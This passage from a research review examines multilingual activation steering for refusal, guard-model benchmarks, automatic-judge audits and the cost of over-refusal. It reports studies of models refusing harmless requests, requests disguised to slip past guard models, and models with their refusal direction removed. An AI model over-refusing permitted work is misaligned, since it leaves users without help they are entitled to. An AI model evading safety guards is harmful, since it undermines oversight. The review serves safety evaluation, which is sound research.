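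A conditional method for refusal should repeat the trigger's decision, so high efficiency would be a good result. For a claim about reasoning, high efficiency is much weaker evidence. A direct test would give the intervention the wrong label. If the model then nearly always gave the wrong answer, its own reasoning would be contributing little.

### Mistral's combined score

Maraia and colleagues also report a ratio that combines accuracy with the content effect:

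ratio = accuracy / overall content effect

Outside English, Mistral's ratio fell from 5.45 to 3.89 even though its accuracy rose. The paper attributes this drop to the English probe. The results for individual languages support that explanation, but they also show that the ratio is a poor measure.

In the six high-resource languages, Mistral's average ratio roughly doubled, from 2.5 to 5.2. The ratio fell from 2.53 to 1.29 in Bengali, from 9.89 to 1.72 in Swahili and from 19.30 to 0.99 in Telugu, and these drops lowered the overall average.

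The overall content effect is the average of two gaps. One is the difference in accuracy between arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions. The other is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, calculated separately for plausible and implausible conclusions and then averaged. As a result, two very different kinds of mistake get the same score:

| Accuracy in percent | Model that always answers "valid" | Model that judges only by plausibility |
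|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100 | 100 |
| Valid, implausible | 100 | 0 |
| Invalid, plausible | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid, implausible | 0 | 100 |
| All arguments | 50 | 50 |
| Overall content effect | 50 | 50 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1 |

Steered Mistral's accuracy of 49.6% and ratio of 0.99 in Telugu fit either column. More likely, the probe gave nearly every Telugu argument the same label and the model repeated it. That would happen if Telugu shifted all the probe's scores to one side of its threshold. A few labelled Telugu arguments might then be enough to fix the problem, as a few labelled examples were for some of Aziz and colleagues' harmfulness triggers. But the paper reports neither the probe's accuracy in each language nor its AUROC, so the scores for valid and invalid arguments may also overlap.

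The unsteered Telugu ratio of 19.30 does not indicate good reasoning either. Mistral was right only 58.6% of the time, and the ratio is high because its mistakes happened to be spread evenly. A model that answered at random would also have a very high ratio, because its content effect would be near zero.

The organisers of SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition on this problem, use a score that avoids rewarding random answers in this way. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula, where CE is the content effect in percentage points:

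score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

If the content effect is zero, the score equals the accuracy, so random answers score about 50. But even a small content effect lowers the score sharply. In the hardest multilingual test, Shaikh and colleagues reported an accuracy of 89.06% and a content effect of 2.89 points, for a score of only 37.78. For comparisons between languages, accuracy in each of the four categories is easier to interpret than either combined score.

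### Steering without a separate probe

A follow-up, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026), does not use the probe. At each steered layer, a small neural network trained on English arguments predicts the activation for an abstract version of the argument. The method then moves the model's activations part of the way towards this prediction.

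The score is accuracy × (1 − bias), where bias is the gap in accuracy between arguments whose plausibility points to the right answer and those whose plausibility points to the wrong one. Averaged over six models, it rose from 58.1 to 97.0 in English, from 47.8 to 85.6 in six high-resource languages and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The gap between languages therefore persisted without the probe.

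The network may still act as a hidden classifier. Training pulls its predictions towards abstract arguments with the same validity and pushes them away from those with the opposite validity, so it learns to separate valid from invalid arguments. In English, all six models were also more accurate on arguments with content when steered than on purely abstract arguments when unsteered, by 4% to 17%. Removing distracting content would not obviously explain this gain, so the network probably supplies part of the answer.

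Fine-tuning also left a large gap. On the three models with results for both methods, fine-tuning averaged 66.9 in the low-resource languages, compared with 63.8 for steering. This suggests the weakness in those languages is not specific to steering.

### Gates for language and behaviour together

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, studied requests with two requirements, such as answering in Arabic and being humorous. They use Hsu and colleagues' linear gate, which computes a steering strength from the activation, and give each requirement its own gate and direction:

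h′ = h + (w₁ · h + b₁)d₁ + (w₂ · h + b₂)d₂

The directions d₁ and d₂ are differences of averages, computed at every layer. The directions for behaviour come only from English text. Training changes only the gates.

Gates trained separately can interfere with each other. Suppose a humour gate has w = (0, 0.5) and b = 1, so that an activation of (2, 1) gets a strength of 1.5. If language steering at an earlier layer has already moved that activation to (2, 5), the gate gives it a strength of 3.5 instead. A trigger has the same problem when its threshold no longer fits after a change of language.

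To avoid this, Gurgurov and colleagues first train the gates separately, then train each pair together with both interventions active. Joint training uses 60 examples per pair and takes about four and a half minutes on one A100 GPU.

The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, nine target languages and seven pairs of opposing behaviours, such as formal and informal, toxic and non-toxic, or refusing and complying. The score is the harmonic mean of success at producing the target language, success at producing the behaviour and, for most behaviours, relevance to the question. A harmonic mean penalises a low score on any one part more than an ordinary average does, so scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 give 0.5 instead of 0.75.

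| Method | Average | Highest language | Lowest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gates | 82.5 | Spanish, 85.3 | Korean and Arabic, 79.7 |
| Second gate adapted to a fixed first gate | 78.3 | English, 81.8 | Arabic, 74.2 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 72.4 | German, 76.5 | Japanese, 63.4 |
| Independent gates | 64.8 | English, 71.2 | Japanese, 51.2 |
| Constant strength | 49.6 | English, 70.6 | Arabic, 26.5 |

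Jointly trained gates score almost 18 points higher than independent gates and nearly remove the differences between target languages. On Llama-3.1-8B, they apply stronger simultaneous steering than independent gates do, and more often with opposite signs. The improvement therefore doesn't come from preventing the two interventions from overlapping or opposing each other.

The constant-strength baseline is probably weaker than it needs to be, because it applies the same strength at every layer. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) found that constant vectors can combine well if each is added at its own best layer. Steering the language worked best at earlier layers, while steering toward short answers or compliance with harmful requests worked best at middle layers.

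It is also unclear how much the English directions contribute to the high scores. Hsu and colleagues found that learned gates can make even a random direction work fairly well, so joint gates might succeed in Arabic even with a poor direction for humour. Gurgurov and colleagues tested the effects of changing the gates' training, but measuring the English directions' contribution would require comparing them with random or Arabic directions.

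The study is a good test of how these gates adjust steering strength, but it doesn't test whether they can detect when to steer, because the user wants the chosen behaviour in every test. Even for refusal, the aim is to make the model refuse, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Unseen languages and lost knowledge

The behaviour directions come only from English, but this is also not a pure test of transfer from English, because the language directions come from text in all nine languages and the language gates learn from English sentences paired with translations. Most of the test questions come from a mixture of languages, and the paper treats the nine target languages as languages the gates saw in training.

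A separate test used questions in languages that were new to the gates: Chinese, Portuguese, Hindi, French, Norwegian and Czech in the main text, and Greek in the appendix. The models still had to answer in one of the nine original languages, so the test covers new languages only as input.

On a scale from 0 to 1, joint gates averaged 0.68 in this test, compared with 0.45 for constant-strength steering and 0.79 for prompting with a plain instruction. Joint gates kept a large lead over constant steering but fell behind prompting, which they had beaten by ten points in the main test. Recomputing the steering directions with text from the new languages raised the joint gates' score by only 0.01.

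The drop from 82.5 to 68 may not be entirely due to language, because the new test covers only six style behaviours and leaves out the safety ones. Prompting scored higher on the new test than on the main one, so the style behaviours may suit prompting better. Scores for the same six behaviours in the original languages would separate the effect of language from the effect of the choice of behaviours. The unseen languages include none of the six low-resource languages in Aziz and colleagues' refusal tests, to which transfer would probably be harder.

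Gurgurov and colleagues used four multiple-choice tests to measure how much general knowledge two Llama models lost under steering. Average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with joint gates for two requirements and 41.6% with two constant vectors. Joint gates lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8 points on Llama-3.2-3B. Each figure for combined steering covers only four pairs of language and behaviour, so results for other pairs could differ.

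CAST would have avoided this loss on any question that didn't trigger steering, but nothing in a linear gate's formula turns steering off.

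## How test prompts, translation and judges shape the results

Most multilingual refusal rates come from machine-translated English requests and automated judgments of the answers. Either the translation or the judging can change a refusal rate as much as a change of language does.

### Requests that start out in English

Aziz and colleagues took their main harmful prompts from AdvBench and two other English collections, and used Google Translate to translate them into the other 22 languages. When the prompts were translated back into English, their average similarity in meaning to the originals was at least 88 out of 100 for every language. But this check can't show whether a prompt reads naturally in Khmer or whether Khmer speakers would consider it harmful.

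Models can refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompts have local content. On IndoSafety, the Indonesian benchmark, unsteered Qwen, Gemma and Llama refused 6.0%, 14.9% and 16.2% of harmful requests. On the translated prompts in the six low-resource languages, they refused 28.8%, 70.3% and 32.5%. A lack of training text probably doesn't explain the difference, since Indonesian has far more web text than Khmer or Yoruba. IndoSafety also covers subjects such as misinformation and excessive reliance on chatbots, and the models might answer those requests just as freely in English. Separating the effect of language from that of subject would require testing the same prompts in English.

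### Literal and culturally adapted prompts

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* tests the effect of wording more directly. The researchers translated Do-Not-Answer, an English set of requests that a model should decline, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected these literal translations, then reworded them to suit local usage and culture.

Adapting the prompts made little difference on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. The share of the English harmfulness direction that reappears in the other language was lower with the adapted prompts in 10 of the 12 model-language pairs, by at most 3.2 percentage points. The average probability of starting a standard refusal was 1.05% for the literal prompts and 1.15% for the adapted ones. In Hausa it rose from 3.57% to 3.95%, and in the other three languages it changed by at most 0.02 percentage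 points.

One reason may be that the adaptations were small. In one Swahili pair about opening a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" changes, from *bandia* to *feki*. Native speakers had also corrected the literal prompts, which made them better than raw machine translation. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the errors in studies that use Google Translate alone.

Adaptation can also change a question's meaning. An English question about whether American Indians are genetically less capable became, in the adapted Hausa version, a question about people from India who were born in America. Llama's reply was about India, and the researchers recorded it as irrelevant or confused, although the new wording invites such a reply.

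Oppong and colleagues also report cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 between the directions for literal and adapted prompts. These values are less informative than they look because both directions start from the same harmless prompts. Those prompts came from other datasets, so both directions include whatever sets those datasets apart from Do-Not-Answer. For example, if literal prompts averaged (10, 1), adapted prompts (10, −1) and harmless prompts (0, 0), the two directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the harmless prompts were more like the harmful ones and averaged (9, 0), the directions would be (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine similarity of zero.

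Some of the requests are not clearly harmful either, such as asking a chatbot to prescribe antidepressants or asking whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation. A useful answer to the defamation question would lower the refusal rate without making the model less safe.

### Harms taken from local rules

Translating an English benchmark also carries over its list of harms. *BABELSAFE*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different team from those behind AdaSteer and Latent Guard), instead builds a benchmark from 17 laws, draft laws and policy documents on AI. The benchmark covers 13 language settings, including Arabic, Korean, Turkish and two kinds of French, without machine translation. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language, and language models then wrote requests that break or follow those rules.

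Many of these rules cover duties that a list of weapons, drugs and hate speech leaves out, such as labelling AI-generated content, keeping humans in charge of important decisions and assessing a system before sale. A request for help hiding a missing safety assessment breaks one of these rules without sounding violent or criminal.

The benchmark tests guard models, separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. Its "seed" requests break a rule fairly directly, while its "refined" ones disguise the violation as professional or bureaucratic business. The table gives F1 scores, with averages over six older multilingual benchmarks for comparison.

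| Guard model | Older benchmarks | Seed requests | Refined requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Nemotron-8B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The first four models lose 0.06 to 0.14 when the rules change and much more when the requests are disguised. On refined requests, Qwen3Guard-8B catches only 4% of the violations. The new rules therefore explain only a small part of the drop, and disguise would probably reduce detection in English too. The last model is an exception partly because it received the relevant rule with each request. A steering trigger doesn't receive the rule, and a harmfulness direction computed from AdvBench is unlikely to respond to a missing label.

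BabelSafe has limits as a test of local harms. Five of its 13 language settings draw on the same law, the EU AI Act, and none covers any of the six low-resource languages in the steering tests. The prompts were written directly in each target language, but by language models rather than speakers of that language. Human annotators agreed with 81.6% of the labels overall and 72.6% of those for borderline answers.

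### Checking the automatic judge

Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had judged, 100 in each low-resource language.

| | Judge: refusal | Judge: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human: refusal | 114 | 13 |
| Human: not a refusal | 32 | 441 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 555 answers, or 92.5%. Some agreement would occur by chance, because most answers were not refusals. Two judges who labelled answers at random, but at these overall rates, would agree 64.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement was achieved:

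kappa = (0.925 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648) = 0.787

The judge counted 146 refusals where the humans counted 127. It recognised 89.8% of the real refusals and mistook 6.8% of the other answers for refusals. If those rates held everywhere, then:

measured rate = 0.898 × true rate + 0.068 × (1 − true rate)

A true refusal rate of 5% would appear as 11%, and one of 90% as about 81.5%. The judge would therefore make models look safer where refusals are rarest and make the gap between languages look smaller. But the error rates can't be the same everywhere, because the judge labelled only 4.4% of Qwen's Amharic responses as refusals, below the formula's minimum of 6.8%. Agreement also ranged from 97% in Swahili to 88% in Burmese.

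The effect of the judge's errors on measured refusal selectivity depends on which prompts they occur on. If they were equally common for harmful and harmless prompts, the false refusals would cancel in the subtraction, and measured selectivity would be 83% of its true value. If the judge mainly mistook harmful answers with warnings for refusals, measured selectivity would be too high. The audit pools both kinds of prompt, so either is possible. The annotators also relied on machine translations of the answers, which can hide or add mistakes.

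Changing the judge can affect results more than these averages suggest. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the unsteered Qwen model's over-refusal rose by an average of 12.0 points in Swahili, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, while its refusals of harmful prompts rose by only 0.4 points, so its average selectivity there fell from 22.2 to about 10.6. With PolyGuard as the judge, Llama's refusals of harmful prompts rose from 57.0% to 95.3% in Japanese and from 50.5% to 95.6% in Korean. The gap between English and Japanese shrank from about 36 points to 2. Qwen3Guard's figures for Japanese and Korean were much closer to GPT-4o-mini's, but the human audit covered neither language.

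### Refusals that are only confusion

A model can also fail to help because it doesn't understand the request. When asked in Twi for an offensive joke, Qwen2.5-7B apologised in French, said the question seemed to be in Wolof and asked the user to rephrase it. Counting refusals by looking for apologies could include this reply. Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count requests for clarification as non-refusals.

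Faruna audited 128 outputs of the kind counted as refusals in the clamp experiments, separating real refusals from statements of uncertainty about the language. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 92% of the counted refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were real. On the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, most expressed confusion instead. If that applied to Mistral in Igala, fewer than about 38 points of its 75-point gain would be real refusals. One person labelled all the outputs, and the paper gives no exact share for the smaller models.

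Confusion shouldn't count as safety, even when it prevents harmful help, because the model hasn't detected any harm and would treat a harmless question in the same way. The protection could also disappear if the user rephrased the request or the developer improved the model's Yoruba. The judge's errors also inflate apparent safety, but in those cases the model gives the harmful answer and the judge records a refusal.

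### The cost to ordinary users

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measures how much less helpful safety training makes models on harmless requests. It compares four models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with versions from which others had removed the refusal direction. The prompts were harmless but sounded dangerous, and GPT-4o translated them from English. GPT-5-mini judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The safety cost is the percentage of comparisons that the modified version wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

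Averaged over Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, the penalty was 19.3 points higher than in English on Gemma-3-27B and 10.9 points higher on Qwen2.5-72B. It was only 0.6 points higher on Llama-3.3-70B, and 10.3 points lower on Qwen3-32B. The paper's claim that users of other languages face a higher penalty therefore holds clearly for two of the four models.

Refusals can also do more harm in one language than in another without making the model worse overall. On Gemma, the version without refusals won only 17.5% of the English comparisons and 37.6% of the Vietnamese ones, so the judge still preferred the original model in both languages. Removing the refusal direction had also lowered Gemma's scores on ordinary tasks. Gemma's gap between English and the other languages was still 6.2 points on everyday requests that should not trigger caution, so about a third of its 19.3-point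 gap may have little to do with refusal. For Qwen2.5, the gap disappeared on these everyday requests.

Yoon and colleagues also trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model on data that differed only in 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one copy and ordinary multilingual instructions for the other. The adverse effect was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages, so English safety training can make a model more cautious mainly in English.

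Counting refusals measures only part of the loss in helpfulness, because even when both versions answered, the judge often preferred one for giving more usable or complete information.

Both harmful and harmless prompts are needed for every language, as the study's figures for the two show when combined. The study takes its harmful prompts from MultiJail and its harmless ones from the hardest part of OR-Bench.

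| Model and language | Harmful prompts with unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, English | 5.4% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-27B, Thai | 3.5% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B, Vietnamese | 8.3% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, English | 6.7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, Korean | 10.2% | 9% |

Gemma gives no more unsafe answers in Thai than in English, but it refuses almost twice as many harmless prompts. In Vietnamese it gives more unsafe answers and also refuses more harmless prompts than in English. Qwen3 is more permissive in Korean, so it refuses fewer harmless prompts but gives more unsafe answers. An average over languages would hide these three patterns, which call for different changes to a trigger.

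### A more informative test

Native speakers should write the harmful requests, including some about local concerns, and pair each with a similarly worded harmless request on the same subject. Translating these pairs into English would provide the comparison that IndoSafety lacks. If a model also answers the harmful requests in English, the problem is not specific to the original language.

Researchers should choose the trigger's threshold on prompts outside the test set and fix it before scoring the test. Otherwise, they can pick whichever threshold best suits the test prompts and overstate how well the trigger works. Testing both the original English threshold and one reset with a stated number of examples in the target language would show how much resetting helps. Researchers should also report the remaining misses and false alarms for each language, alongside the AUROC.

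To separate the trigger from the intervention, the same test should be run without steering, with steering only when the trigger fires, and with steering on every prompt. Aziz and colleagues did this for IndoSafety's harmful prompts:

| Model | No steering | Steering when the trigger fires | Steering every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% refused | 68.1% | 71.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.9% refused | 88.7% | 92.7% |
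| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.2% refused | 60.4% | 62.4% |

On Qwen, a trigger that caught every harmful prompt would raise the refusal rate by only 3.4 points, and Qwen would still not refuse 28.5% of the prompts. Running the same three conditions on the paired harmless requests would show how much over-refusal the trigger prevents.

Native speakers should also read a sample of the answers and record confusion separately from refusal. The harmless set needs to be large enough to detect the errors that matter. Faruna's 6% over-refusal rate for Mistral in Igala is 3 refusals out of 50 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 16%.
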